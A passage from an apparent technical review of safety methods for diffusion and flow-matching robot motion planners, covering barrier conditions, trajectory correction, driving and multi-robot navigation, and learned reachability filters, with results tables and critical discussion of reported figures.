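After the last step, the robot executes one command and the procedure starts again. Sayar and colleagues trained their model on demonstrations without obstacles. They tested it with a Franka arm in four simulated scenes, one with fixed obstacles and three with moving ones, and on the physical arm. They report better safety, success rates and planning efficiency than earlier methods. The better starting guess makes the solver more likely to succeed, but it does not guarantee that a permitted trajectory exists when an obstacle moves into the way.

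### A barrier condition on the denoising steps

SafeDiffuser (Xiao et al.) applies the barrier condition from safety filters to the denoising process instead of the robot's motion. As the model refines the plan, this condition limits how fast each waypoint may approach the edge of the safe set.

Let x_t be the planned state at robot time t, halfway through denoising, and let d_t be the change that the network proposes for it in the next denoising step. SafeDiffuser replaces d_t with a change v_t that satisfies

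∇h(x_t) · v_t + λ(h(x_t) − m) ≥ 0,

where h is positive outside the obstacle, λ is the gain and m is a small margin. Among all changes that satisfy the condition at every waypoint, it picks those closest to the network's proposal:

minimise Σ_t |v_t − d_t|² subject to the condition above for every t.

This is again a quadratic program, and SafeDiffuser solves one at each denoising step.

A robot normally starts inside its safe set, but the plan starts as noise, so many waypoints begin inside an obstacle. There h is negative, and the condition forces it to rise. The shortfall m − h must shrink at least as fast as e^(−λk) over k denoising steps. In the maze, Xiao and colleagues used λ = 1 and m = 0.01. A waypoint at an obstacle's centre has h = −1, so its shortfall of 1.01 drops below 0.01 within about 4.6 steps, and the waypoint is outside the obstacle from then on. The model had 256 steps,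 far more than necessary. In practice the last three denoising steps were enough, and Xiao and colleagues used ten as a precaution.

The proof covers every finished plan if the margin is large enough for the number of steps and the quadratic program always has a solution. In the maze, the worst constraint value over 100 runs rose from −0.983 to +0.010, which corresponds to a position outside the obstacle's edge by about half a per cent of its radius. The task score fell only from 1.60 to 1.52. The same condition kept the planned height of two simulated walking robots below a roof and the planned joint angles of an arm within their limits. The arm's reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly because the limits prevented collisions in the simulator.

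Solving the quadratic programs increased the time per denoising step in the maze from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, and the time per plan from 1.5 to about 27 seconds. If only the two constraints closest to being violated are considered, a formula can replace the solver, and each step takes 0.007 seconds.

The method works even better with flow matching, because the network already outputs a velocity and the barrier condition applies to it directly. Dai and colleagues built their planner by combining the method with flow matching. A later planner, SafeFlowMatcher (2026), splits generation into two phases.

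### Local traps

A plan can satisfy the condition at every waypoint and still be useless. Early in denoising the waypoints are scattered at random, so waypoint 40 may lie to the left of an obstacle and waypoint 41 to its right. As the noise disappears, the network pulls them together, since the robot covers only a few centimetres between one waypoint and the next. But the condition prevents a waypoint that is outside the obstacle from entering it again. Unless one of them slides round the edge in the remaining steps, they end up on opposite sides, and the plan jumps across the obstacle even though both waypoints are safe.

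Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, which they define as a waypoint on the edge of an obstacle that is farther than a set threshold from the previous waypoint. A robot that follows such a plan has to either jump or drive through the obstacle. A classical planner would detect this because it checks the segments between waypoints as well as the waypoints.

Xiao and colleagues call the version described so far the robust variant, and every plan it produced in the maze had at least two trapped points. They propose two alternatives that let waypoints cross obstacles while the plan is still noisy.

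The relaxed variant adds a slack variable to the condition. The slack's weight is large until the last ten denoising steps, when it drops to zero and the condition becomes strict.

The time-varying variant makes the obstacle grow during denoising. For most of the process, the obstacle is so small that no waypoint is inside it. It reaches about 71% of its full radius five steps before the end and more than 99% at the last step. The growing obstacle pushes waypoints aside after they have settled into a coherent path.

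| Planner in the maze | Worst constraint value | Task score | Plans with a trapped point | Plans with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | −0.983 | 1.60 | not reported | not reported |
| Robust | 0.010 | 1.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Relaxed | 0.010 | 1.56 | 46% | 17% |
| Time-varying | 0.003 | 1.54 | 47% | 21% |

Solving the relaxed variant with a formula reduced the share of trapped plans, which contain a jump, to 36%, the lowest in the test.

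The task scores do not measure this problem. The maze score depends on how close the robot is to the target, with no penalty for its route, so a robot that cuts through an obstacle to reach the next waypoint can score as well as one that goes around it.

### The guarantee covers the plan, not the robot

The larger objection to SafeDiffuser and related methods is that the proof does not cover how the robot moves from one waypoint to the next, given its mass and motors. The barrier condition guarantees only that waypoints outside the obstacle stay outside it from one generation step to the next. Xiao and colleagues state that they impose the condition on the denoising process instead of the robot's dynamics, and suggest adding a lower-level barrier-based controller to keep the robot safe between waypoints.

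When a plan contains both states and commands, the correction may change the states without changing the commands to match. For example, if a walking robot must keep its body below a roof, the smallest change that satisfies the height limit alters the planned heights but not the motor torques for the same time steps. The network may adjust the torques in later denoising steps, but nothing requires it to. If it doesn't, the planned states show the robot ducking while the torques would still make it jump.

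Jang and colleagues measured the gap on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its torso had to stay below 1.5 metres for 1,000 control steps of 8 milliseconds. All planners replanned from the robot's measured state as it moved, which should have favoured those that plan a whole trajectory.

| Planner | All planned waypoints met the constraint | Runs that broke the height limit | Score | Time per action |
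|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with guidance | no | 80% | 17.4 | 592 ms |
| SafeDiffuser | yes | 85% | 16.6 | 1,012 ms |
| Flow matching with a barrier condition | yes | 60% | 25.6 | 818 ms |
| SafeFlowMatcher | yes | 99% | 13.5 | 830 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | yes | 0% | 51.4 | 7.3 ms |

SafeDiffuser's plans met the constraint in every run, but the robot violated it in 85% of runs. These planners would also be too slow for a physical robot of this kind, since SafeDiffuser takes one second to plan an action that lasts 8 milliseconds. The experiments avoid this problem because the simulation pauses during planning.

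There are reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. They come from the paper's table, but its text gives a violation range of 46–85% for the barrier-based planners. The scores also disagree with earlier ones. Plain Diffuser scored 71.2 in this test, and SafeDiffuser kept less than a quarter of that score. In Xiao and colleagues' own Hopper test, which used a different roof constraint, SafeDiffuser kept about 95% of the unconstrained score. Researchers seldom tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, but poor tuning of rival methods can't be the only reason for the gap between the planners, because three of the four researchers behind SafeStreamingFlow also wrote SafeFlowMatcher, which did worst of all.

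Giaretta and colleagues confirm it independently. In two mazes with added obstacles, only 4% and 0% of their SafeDiffuser rollouts were free of collisions.

### One generation step for each robot step

SafeStreamingFlow closes the gap because its generation time and robot time coincide. It starts from the robot's current state x_t and predicts how that state should change over the next moment:

x_(t+Δt) = x_t + Δt F(x_t, t, start, goal).

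The learned function F has the same role as the velocity field in flow matching. Jang and colleagues train F to match the demonstration's rate of change at time t, minus a term proportional to the deviation from the demonstration, so that a robot that has drifted off tends to return.

In each control cycle, the network predicts the next position and velocity, a simple controller computes the command to reach them, and a barrier filter corrects the command if necessary. The planner then continues from the state the robot actually reaches, which is not possible while executing a fixed action chunk.

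The commands in these tests are mostly accelerations, which change the robot's position only after a delay. The filter therefore looks two steps ahead. With p_t for the position and a and b for two gains, the condition is

h(p_(t+2)) ≥ (2 − a − b) h(p_(t+1)) − (1 − a)(1 − b) h(p_t).

In the mazes, Jang and colleagues set a = 0.15 and b = 0.08. If h is 0.30 now and will be 0.27 at the next step, it must be at least 0.243 at the step after that. Since h falls by 0.030 in the first step and may fall by at most 0.027 in the second, the robot has to slow down as it gets closer.

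Filtering only the executed step also saves computation. In the largest maze, a plan has 384 time steps and the earlier planners use 256 generation steps, so they correct 98,304 intermediate states per plan. SafeStreamingFlow solves at most 384 small problems. It took 3.5 seconds in total per trajectory, compared with 10.1 for SafeDiffuser. The time falls by a smaller factor than the number of problems because a graphics card can solve many of SafeDiffuser's problems at once, while the streaming planner has to run its network step by step.

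The first version of the network received both position and velocity. It learned to predict the next position by adding the current velocity to the current position, which is nearly correct over one time step and needs no information about the goal. Its training loss for position, which measures how well it fitted the recordings, was more than ten times lower than that of the final design, but in the largest maze it reached the goal in only 5.8% of runs when it planned from the measured state. When Jang and colleagues hid the velocity from the part of the network that predicts position, the success rate rose to 89.7%.

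### What the streaming planner achieved

The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot reached its goal, and the share in which it did so without entering a forbidden region.

| Planner | Large maze, reached goal | Large maze, safe success | Warehouse, reached goal | Warehouse, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* with a known map | 92% | 86% | 56% | 56% |
| Diffuser | 74% | 25% | 50% | 35% |
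| SafeDiffuser | 69% | 13% | 47% | 34% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 68% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| SafeStreamingFlow, planning from the measured state | 88% | 88% | 51% | 51% |
| SafeStreamingFlow, planning ahead | 84% | 76% | 57% | 51% |

SafeDiffuser was safe less often than plain Diffuser in the large maze, although its filter used a wider safety margin than the test did. SafeDiffuser's local traps probably account for part of the difference.

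The last row gives the fairest comparison, because the planners that generate whole trajectories could not restart from the middle of a run. Even there, the streaming planner had a safe success rate of 76% in the large maze, against 13–25% for the other generative planners in the table. RRT* did about as well as the best learned planner in the maze and slightly better in the warehouse. The benchmarks therefore show that a learned planner can match a classical one when the obstacles are known, but they don't show that it should replace it.

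The gap between plan and motion reappeared in a car-racing simulation, where the streaming planner received no feedback from the car. On one track, its plans cleared an obstacle by 6 to 12 cm, but the car strayed from its plan by about 17 cm, and 20% of runs entered the forbidden region. Aligning the two kinds of time thus helps only if the planner also receives the measured state or the margin covers the car's tracking error.

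Jang and colleagues also do not prove that the filter is recursively feasible, so it may find no safe command. In the largest maze, the solver failed at 0.125% of steps, or about once every two full-length runs on average. Most failures did no harm, but about 3% of runs in one set of tests entered an obstacle.

All the tests took place in simulation with a known model of the robot, and the filter was given the shape and position of the obstacles it covered. In the warehouse, it covered two circular regions but not the shelves, so the robot's only protection against hitting the shelves was that its demonstrations had avoided them. The same was true of the walls of the racing track.

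### Constraining only the finished trajectory

DiRecT, the planner of Giaretta and colleagues, refines a whole trajectory as usual but changes what the constraint applies to. They argue that a partially denoised trajectory is not yet a plan, so it should not have to satisfy constraints meant for plans.

For example, enforcing a speed limit near the start of denoising makes the network's next prediction unreliable. At that stage the array is almost pure noise, and neighbouring entries typically differ by about 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation. A projection that limits this difference to, say, a few hundredths removes nearly all the noise and leaves a smooth curve. The network was never trained on arrays this smooth at this noise level.

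DiRecT instead estimates the finished trajectory that the noisy array is heading for. The network's noise prediction provides the estimate, by reversing the formula that added the noise:

x̂ = (x^k − √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε_θ(x^k, k, o)) / √ᾱ_k.

A solver finds the permitted trajectory y that is closest to x̂, with an optional cost for other goals such as smoothness. The algorithm then shifts the noisy array by a scaled version of the correction:

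x^k ← x^k + √ᾱ_k (y − x̂).

When ᾱ_k is 0.01, the array moves by only a tenth of the correction, which is small compared with the noise. The shift grows as the noise decreases, and at the last step the planner returns y. The plan therefore satisfies the constraints whenever the problem at that step has a solution.

That guarantee is no stronger than the one a single projection at the end would give. The corrections improve the quality of the plan by steering the sample towards a permitted route while it can still change. In Giaretta and colleagues' test with several robots, DiRecT produced safer trajectories than projecting only the finished sample.

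DiRecT relies on a model of how the robot actually moves. Giaretta and colleagues fitted linear equations of motion to the training data and required every plan to satisfy them, so that the robot would stay close to the plan. They gave the competing methods the same equations. They report the share of 100 rollouts that had no collision or other violation.

| Method | Broad maze | Narrow maze | Arm among pillars | Planning time, arm |
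|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0.2 s |
| Guidance | 4% | 0% | 88% | 6.6 s |
| Projection at each step | 22% | 78% | 77% | 1.4 s |
| SafeDiffuser, robust variant | 4% | 0% | 37% | 18.9 s |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% | 0.7 s |

The percentages of safe rollouts in the mazes don't measure whether the robot reached its goal. Projection kept 78% of rollouts safe in the narrow maze, but its task score there was 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT, so most of its safe robots made little progress. On the arm, DiRecT completed the task in all 100 rollouts, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

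The planning times for SafeDiffuser are not typical of the method, because Giaretta and colleagues combined it with the equations of motion and a general-purpose solver. DiRecT took 18 seconds in the broad maze and 98 seconds in the narrow one. The planning time of 0.7 seconds on the arm would be acceptable around fixed pillars but not around a moving hand.

Simple constraints can be imposed with little loss in task performance. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block under a speed limit, 65% of samples from an unconstrained diffusion policy stayed within the limit. With DiRecT, all samples did, and the average completion score hardly changed (0.924 against 0.928), but each plan took 0.37 seconds instead of 0.14.

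### A stopping manoeuvre inside every sample

Kim and colleagues' planner, Safe Model Predictive Diffusion, gives the strongest guarantee of the methods in this section. It does so by replacing the learned model with a cost function and equations of motion that an engineer supplies, and using the denoising procedure to solve an ordinary optimisation problem.

At each of 100 denoising steps, the planner samples 20,000 random command sequences around its current estimate and simulates the resulting motions. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with a lower cost, and moves the estimate towards the average. The cost function and the simulation replace the demonstrations used by a learned planner. Every simulated trajectory automatically obeys the equations of motion.

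The planner uses the same kind of safety check as PACS and RAIL, but applies it to every candidate. For each command in turn, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. If the manoeuvre would fail, the planner replaces that command and all later ones with the backup manoeuvre it verified one step earlier.

All 20,000 candidates are then safe, and the planner can compare them by cost alone. Without the check, nearly all random candidates in a crowded space would break a constraint and contribute nothing useful to the average. Kim and colleagues report that the check made the search much more efficient.

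Averaging routes that pass to the left and right of an obstacle can produce a route that hits it, so the planner also runs the final, averaged trajectory through the same procedure before the vehicle uses it.

Kim and colleagues tested the planner on automated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 random starting positions for each of three simulated vehicles.

| Method | Success: car | Success: tractor and trailer | Success: tractor and trailer with limited acceleration | Runs with a violation, same order |
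|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the cost | 100% | 64% | 81% | 0%, 36%, 19% |
| Guidance | 89% | 51% | 80% | 4%, 43%, 20% |
| Stopping manoeuvre in every sample | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Planning took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds on a graphics card. It took longest for the vehicle with limited acceleration, because the planner has to simulate a longer braking manoeuvre for it. In an existing navigation system for tractors with trailers, the planner cut the time needed to find a path from several minutes to less than a second.

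The proof shows that the vehicle stays safe indefinitely, even after the plan ends, provided that it starts in a state where it can remain safe (such as standing still), the equations of motion are exact, and every obstacle is known. The tests used only stationary obstacles. The planner checks the vehicle only every 0.25 seconds and assumes that nothing goes wrong in between. At one metre a second, the vehicle covers 25 cm between checks, so an engineer would need shorter intervals or a margin in a tight parking space.

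Whether the method can replace a learned planner depends on the task. For parking, the cost function needs little more than the distance and angle to the parking space. The feeding task of Römer and colleagues has no such simple cost function, so it needs a planner that learns from demonstrations. DiRecT and SafeStreamingFlow can use demonstrations, but their constraints still require a model of the robot and a formula for each forbidden region.

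## Navigation among people, vehicles and other robots

An engineer has to know where a forbidden region is to write a formula for it. A robot that travels through a building or along a street learns where these regions are only as obstacles come within range of its sensors. People and vehicles also respond to the robot, so its plan changes how they move.

Speed makes both problems worse because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.56 m to stop. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 m from 50 km/h and 55 m from 100 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. If a parked van hides everything beyond 14 m, a car travelling at 50 km/h therefore cannot stop within the visible distance.

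Stopping can itself be dangerous. PACS and RAIL, the two filters that keep a stopping motion ready, treat a robot at rest as safe. But Ku and Lyu (2026) argue in *PC-Diffuser* that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic. A walking robot may also fall if it freezes its joints halfway up a stair with one foot in the air. Such robots may have no safe resting state nearby, which both filters require.

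### Navigating from camera images

Many learned navigation systems work from camera images without a map. *UniNav* (2026) summarizes their history. GNM learned a single policy from recordings of several kinds of robot, and ViNT added a transformer network. NoMaD, first released in 2023, replaced their single predicted motion with a diffusion policy, which can sample paths into either branch at a fork in a corridor.

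NoMaD can work with or without a goal. A transformer combines the current and recent camera images with an optional picture of the destination, which a mask can hide (*ODG-NoMaD*, 2026). The diffusion model then produces paths towards the place shown or, if there is no picture or it is masked, a varied set of short paths that suit the surroundings. NoMaD does not check any of these paths for collisions.

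Later systems add information about obstacles in different ways. NavDP trains a second network to score the sampled paths and selects the safest, which helps only if at least one sample is safe. NaviDiffusor guides denoising with a cost function. FlowNav replaces diffusion with flow matching for speed and adds depth estimated from a single camera. LoGoPlanner adds estimates of the robot's position and of distances in metres. ODG-NoMaD leaves the trained network unchanged. It uses a map of passable ground from an overhead camera to pick a direction clear of obstacles, then steers the samples that way. It tracks the robot's position by adding up its movements from a known start, so a tracking error would shift the chosen direction relative to the real obstacles.

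*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) tested several of the leading camera-based models on physical robots and found that the newer ones, based on transformers and diffusion, consistently failed to avoid collisions. *WAM-Nav* (2026) attributes collisions in cluttered places to policies that go straight from image to action without predicting what the robot will see next. It proposes a model that makes this prediction, as *UniNav* does. The real-world tests show that these policies collide, but not whether the missing prediction is the cause.

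### Planning a car's path together with its neighbours'

Planners for driving usually start from a list of nearby vehicles and their positions, so they can handle each vehicle separately. DiffusionPlanner (Zheng et al., 2025) denoises the car's future trajectory together with those of nearby vehicles. Each point in a trajectory is a position and a heading. Because the model refines all the trajectories at once, a sample in which the car turns left can also show an oncoming vehicle slowing down.

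This captures some of how drivers respond to one another. But because its training data contain many courteous drivers, the model may generate an oncoming driver who slows down, even though the real one may not.

PACS avoids such guesses by computing every position a person could reach. On a road, that method would leave almost no room to drive. If an oncoming car can speed up or brake at 5 m/s², its position three seconds from now is uncertain by 22.5 m in each direction, even if it stays in its lane. The safety of a driving planner therefore has to depend on some prediction of what other drivers will do.

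### How PC-Diffuser corrects a drive

Ku and Lyu start from DiffusionPlanner and apply a barrier condition to the simulated drive that would result from the plan, not to the denoising process as SafeDiffuser does. PC-Diffuser repeats five operations at every denoising step:

1. It estimates the finished trajectories from the noisy ones, with the formula that DiRecT also uses.
2. It lists every vehicle whose predicted trajectory comes too close to the car's, and keeps that vehicle on the list for the remaining steps.
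3. A tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the planned points, and a simple model of a car with one front and one rear wheel simulates the drive.
4. A barrier filter adjusts the speed at each moment of the simulated drive but leaves the steering alone.
5. The planner adds noise to the corrected drive and passes it to the next denoising step.

PC-Diffuser uses a distance measure designed for cars. It represents each car as a capsule, which is the line from the middle of the car's front to the middle of its rear, surrounded by a margin of half the car's width. A circle that covers a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has a radius of 2.42 m, so two such circles overlap whenever the cars' centres are less than 4.85 m apart. Two cars passing in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m apart would therefore count as a collision. With capsules, the two lines stay 3.5 m apart, and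 subtracting both half-widths leaves 1.7 m of clearance.

With the steering fixed, the barrier condition becomes a speed limit. Let h be the clearance in metres beyond the required margin. If the car drives straight at a stationary vehicle, h decreases at the car's speed v, so the condition is v ≤ λh. With λ = 1 per second, the car may drive at up to 10 m/s when h is 10 m and up to 5 m/s when h is 5 m. The car stays on its planned path and slows down, as the sorting arm does under PACS.

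Ku and Lyu prove that some speed always satisfies the condition, because at zero speed h stops falling. But their formula for the change in h includes only the planning car's motion. If the other vehicle keeps approaching, h falls even when the car is stopped. The optimisation that selects the speed also has no braking limit, so the car may not be able to slow to the permitted speed in time. Under the model's assumptions, the proof therefore rules out collisions caused by the car's own motion, but not all collisions.

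### What PC-Diffuser achieved

Ku and Lyu tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The surrounding vehicles adjust their speed in response to the car, using a standard car-following formula. The main test used the 68 scenarios in which DiffusionPlanner had crashed, about 7% of a standard set. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, but a serious at-fault collision reduces it to zero.

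| Method added to DiffusionPlanner | Collision rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance with a distance cost | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81.4% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.6% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.6% | 0.07 |
| Predictive control with barrier conditions | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The 100% collision rate results from how Ku and Lyu chose the scenarios, and sampling the same planner again might have avoided some of the crashes. Collision rates were still 74–89% with the five other additions, so chance probably explains little of the fall to 10%. Ku and Lyu's percentages fit 70 scenarios better than 68, but a difference of two would not change the result.

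In one scenario, a car has to turn left into a congested lane while two vehicles approach from the other direction. DiffusionPlanner and its guided version both turn smoothly and hit one of the vehicles. SafeDiffuser produces a trajectory that no car could drive. The predictive controller avoids the collision by swerving into the oncoming lane. PC-Diffuser waits and then turns.

On the full standard set, the driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The 68 crash scenarios account for about 0.04 of that gain (7% of the set times an average gain of 0.59), so the correction seems to have done little harm in the others. On a separate set of 280 difficult scenarios, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

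Ku and Lyu also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the tracking controller with a simpler rule that ignores what the car can physically do raised the collision rate to 21.3%. Correcting only the finished plan raised it to 16.9%, but this version took only 1.5 times as long as DiffusionPlanner. The full method takes five times as long as DiffusionPlanner and produces two plans a second, so a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m between plans.

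Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to the simulator, whose vehicles sometimes converge on the car from all sides. This is plausible, but the method could also contribute, because it can't steer around a vehicle, its speed formula ignores the other vehicle's motion, and its slack variable permits constraint violations. The tests did not use a physical car.

### A flow-matching planner with a predictive controller

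A small robot in a cluttered room can often go around an obstacle, whereas a car on a road has to keep to its lane. In *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) therefore use a generative model to propose the route and let a predictive controller leave it to avoid something the model had no information about.

The model is a variant of flow matching that needs few integration steps. Holzmann and colleagues trained it on about 1,800 demonstrations in which an operator steered a simulated robot around fixed obstacles. The model outputs smooth curves without timing, because the controller sets the speed along them. At the start, the system samples a batch of curves and picks one that avoids the known obstacles.

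Every 50 ms, the controller computes commands for the next few seconds. It minimises the distance from the curve and favours progress, subject to three hard requirements: the motion must obey the robot's equations and speed limits, stay clear of every obstacle the sensors currently detect, and end back on the curve. A large obstacle may make it impossible to return to the curve within a short time, so the system runs up to 15 copies of the controller that plan 1 to 3.8 seconds ahead and uses the solution that covers the shortest time.

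Once the robot has passed the obstacle, the generative model proposes a new route, starting from a mixture of 75% of the controller's predicted path and 25% noise. This keeps the new curves close to a motion that already avoids the obstacle, and two integration steps are then enough. Holzmann and colleagues also tried using guidance to steer the curves away from new obstacles. With so few steps, weak guidance had hardly any effect, and strong guidance risked pushing the curves away from the demonstrations.

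The experiments covered four arrangements of unexpected obstacles, with ten simulated runs for each setting. When the controllers' horizon was 1.8 seconds or less, some runs failed. With a 3.8-second horizon, every run succeeded except one, in a version that requested new routes at a different moment. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 5.7 m in 3.8 seconds, enough to complete a detour that does not fit into the 2.7 m it covers in 1.8 seconds. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

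Any solution the optimiser finds is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints for the sensed obstacles over the period it covers, provided that the equations are right. Holzmann and colleagues do not prove that a solution will always exist, and they say that they prioritised practical performance over formal constraints. All the experiments were run in simulation with stationary obstacles. The simulated robot's commands are velocities, so in its equations it can stop at once, and the tests do not cover braking distance. A physical robot moving at 1.5 m/s would have to reserve the 0.56 m braking distance given at the start of this section, or more on a slippery floor.

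Ku and Lyu's filter and this controller both need equations of motion. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, address robots that have no such equations, only a simulator that returns an outcome for each command. They stop the diffusion model once it has settled on a route, then refine that route with an evolutionary search, which tries many variants and needs no gradients. They report safe, smooth trajectories that reach the goal, though such a planner can only be as accurate as its simulator.

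### Several robots that avoid each other

When several robots share a space, each one is a moving obstacle for the others. On a floor divided into 50 by 50 cells, one robot has 2,500 possible positions, and 20 robots have about 10⁶⁸ combinations of positions. The number of pairs that must not collide also grows, from one for two robots to 190 for 20.

Conflict-based search avoids the huge joint space by first planning for each robot as if it were alone. It then looks for the first collision between the planned trajectories. Suppose robots A and B both enter a doorway at second 12. The search creates two versions of the problem, one that bars A from the doorway at second 12 and one that bars B. It replans for the restricted robot in each version and continues until it finds a set of trajectories without conflicts.

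*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (He, Shaoul and Li, 2026) uses a diffusion planner called MDOC for the individual trajectories. Like the parking planner of Kim and colleagues, MDOC uses no demonstrations and simulates and averages random command sequences. It changes any command that would reduce the distance to an obstacle too quickly, whereas the parking planner switches to a stopping manoeuvre when a sequence is unsafe. When the search forbids a place at a certain moment, MDOC treats that place as an obstacle, a small sphere that exists only at that moment.

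In simulation, MDOC found plans for up to 20 robots on small maps and 40 on larger ones within a 500-second limit. The baselines include KCBS, a classical planner that combines conflict-based search with a random tree, and MMD-CBS, a learned planner that combines conflict-based search with diffusion models trained on RRT* trajectories. In a test where robots had to swap places across a circle, KCBS's success rate fell steadily beyond five robots. MMD-CBS failed beyond ten robots on an empty map and beyond twelve on a map with long, thin obstacles. MDOC planned five to ten times faster than MMD-CBS. Shaoul and Li worked on both methods, so careless tuning of MMD-CBS is a less likely explanation for the difference.

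Some of the difference comes from the demonstrations used to train MMD-CBS. On the map with long obstacles, it sent all six robots through the same narrow passage, as in its training data, and they got in each other's way. MDOC sent two through the passage and the rest around the outside. MMD-CBS also needed retraining for every map. MDOC's advantage was smaller on a map with randomly placed obstacles, where its success rate was similar to MMD-CBS's and did not always reach 100%.

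For a single robot in a narrow passage, He and colleagues compare MDOC with RRT*. All of MDOC's candidate trajectories got through without a collision on both test maps, while only 66.1% of the points in the RRT* tree on one map and 41.7% on the other belonged to paths that did. Adding a point to a tree takes far less computation than simulating a whole trajectory many times, so these percentages don't show that MDOC is faster.

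The safety proof for MDOC assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that a safe command exists at every step, and that a margin covers the error from linearizing the equations. It covers only the discrete time steps, not the motion between them. The proof also assumes that the final command satisfies all the conditions, but MDOC saves time by correcting violated conditions one by one, and a correction that avoids one robot may move the command towards another. The main experiments used robots that can change velocity instantly. All the planning took place before the robots moved, so a person who walked into the area would make the plan invalid.

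### Sharing the duty to give way

Robots without a central planner have to share responsibility for keeping a safe distance from each other. Suppose two robots approach each other and the barrier condition allows the gap between them to shrink at no more than 0.2 m/s. If each robot treats the other as stationary and moves towards it at 0.2 m/s, the gap shrinks at 0.4 m/s. If they split the limit equally, each can approach at up to 0.1 m/s. But if both robots need to go through the same doorway, an equal split can leave them facing each other indefinitely.

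*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeDiffuser to multiple robots. In the centralised version, a single optimisation problem imposes the safety conditions for all robots and all pairs at each denoising step. In the decentralised version, each robot solves its own problem using its neighbours' predicted positions and adds a margin proportional to the possible prediction error. To prevent deadlock, the planner can give two robots unequal shares of the responsibility for avoiding each other, loosen the conditions early in denoising, and add a condition that requires progress towards the goal. By default, the conditions apply only to the first point of each plan, and a filter also checks each command before the robot carries it out.

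The test used a simulated maze of 36 rooms joined by small doors. The table shows the average number of violations per 700-step run, over three runs.

| Robots | Central, with barriers | Central, without | Decentralised, with barriers | Decentralised, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| 4 | 11 | 43 | 45 | 74 |
| 8 | 40 | 87 | 71 | 89 |

Barriers reduced violations by 54–73% in the central version and by 20–39% in the decentralised one, and the robots reached their goals either way. According to the proof, plans should meet every condition, but violations remained throughout. Ravish and colleagues point out that they count passing within a few centimetres of a wall as a violation. The counts are also noisy. The planner without barriers has no separate central and decentralised versions, yet with four robots it had 43 violations in one comparison and 74 in the other,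 a difference as large as the effect of the barriers.

The experiment provides little evidence about learned planners or how robots avoid each other. The main tests used a hand-written route through the doors instead of a trained model. In one comparison with a small trained network and four robots, there were 62 violations with barriers and 125 without. Ravish and colleagues' violation count includes getting too close to walls, crossing a wall and leaving the maze. It does not include two robots coming too close to each other, although the planner has a condition against this.

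## Learning which situations and actions are unsafe

The filters and constrained planners described so far need a formula for each forbidden region, such as a circle around an obstacle. Many household hazards have no such formula. An arm can spill an open bag of sweets while touching only the bag. It may also have to push one block gently to reach another, so contact alone does not mean failure. A full cup can safely pass over any part of a table except where there is a laptop. Researchers have tried learning such limits from examples, deriving them from language, and training the policy itself to break them less often.

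### The point of no return

The theory for learning a limit comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, whose value V is the smallest safety margin that the robot will have if it acts as well as possible. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, negative once a failure has happened, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a. The value V(s) then satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

The maximum selects the best action, and the minimum records the worst moment along the way.

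Suppose a cart rolls towards the edge of a table, and ℓ is its distance from the edge in squares. At each step it can change its speed by one square per step. If it is three squares away and moving at three squares per step, it can slow to two, then one, then zero, and stop exactly at the edge, so V = 0. If it starts two squares away at the same speed, the same braking carries it one square over the edge, so V = −1. No action can keep it from going over, even though it is still on the table.

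A filter based on V overrides the policy only when V is close to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, adds up rewards, so a robot can make up for a spill by finishing the task. It can't do this with V, because V is a minimum over time and later events can't raise it.

For a robot arm, researchers train a network to satisfy the equation approximately. They usually add a discount factor γ just below 1:

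V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

With the discount, repeated updates converge to a single solution.

### A filter inside a learned world model

Nobody has equations for f and ℓ when the hazard is a soft bag with loose sweets inside. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both. For f, they use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an array of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state changes with each action. A classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed supplies ℓ. The reinforcement learning that computes V then runs entirely on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills during this step.

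Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They started the car from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable. The filter that worked from images kept the car safe in 240 of them, and a learned filter that received the car's true position and heading kept it safe in 246.

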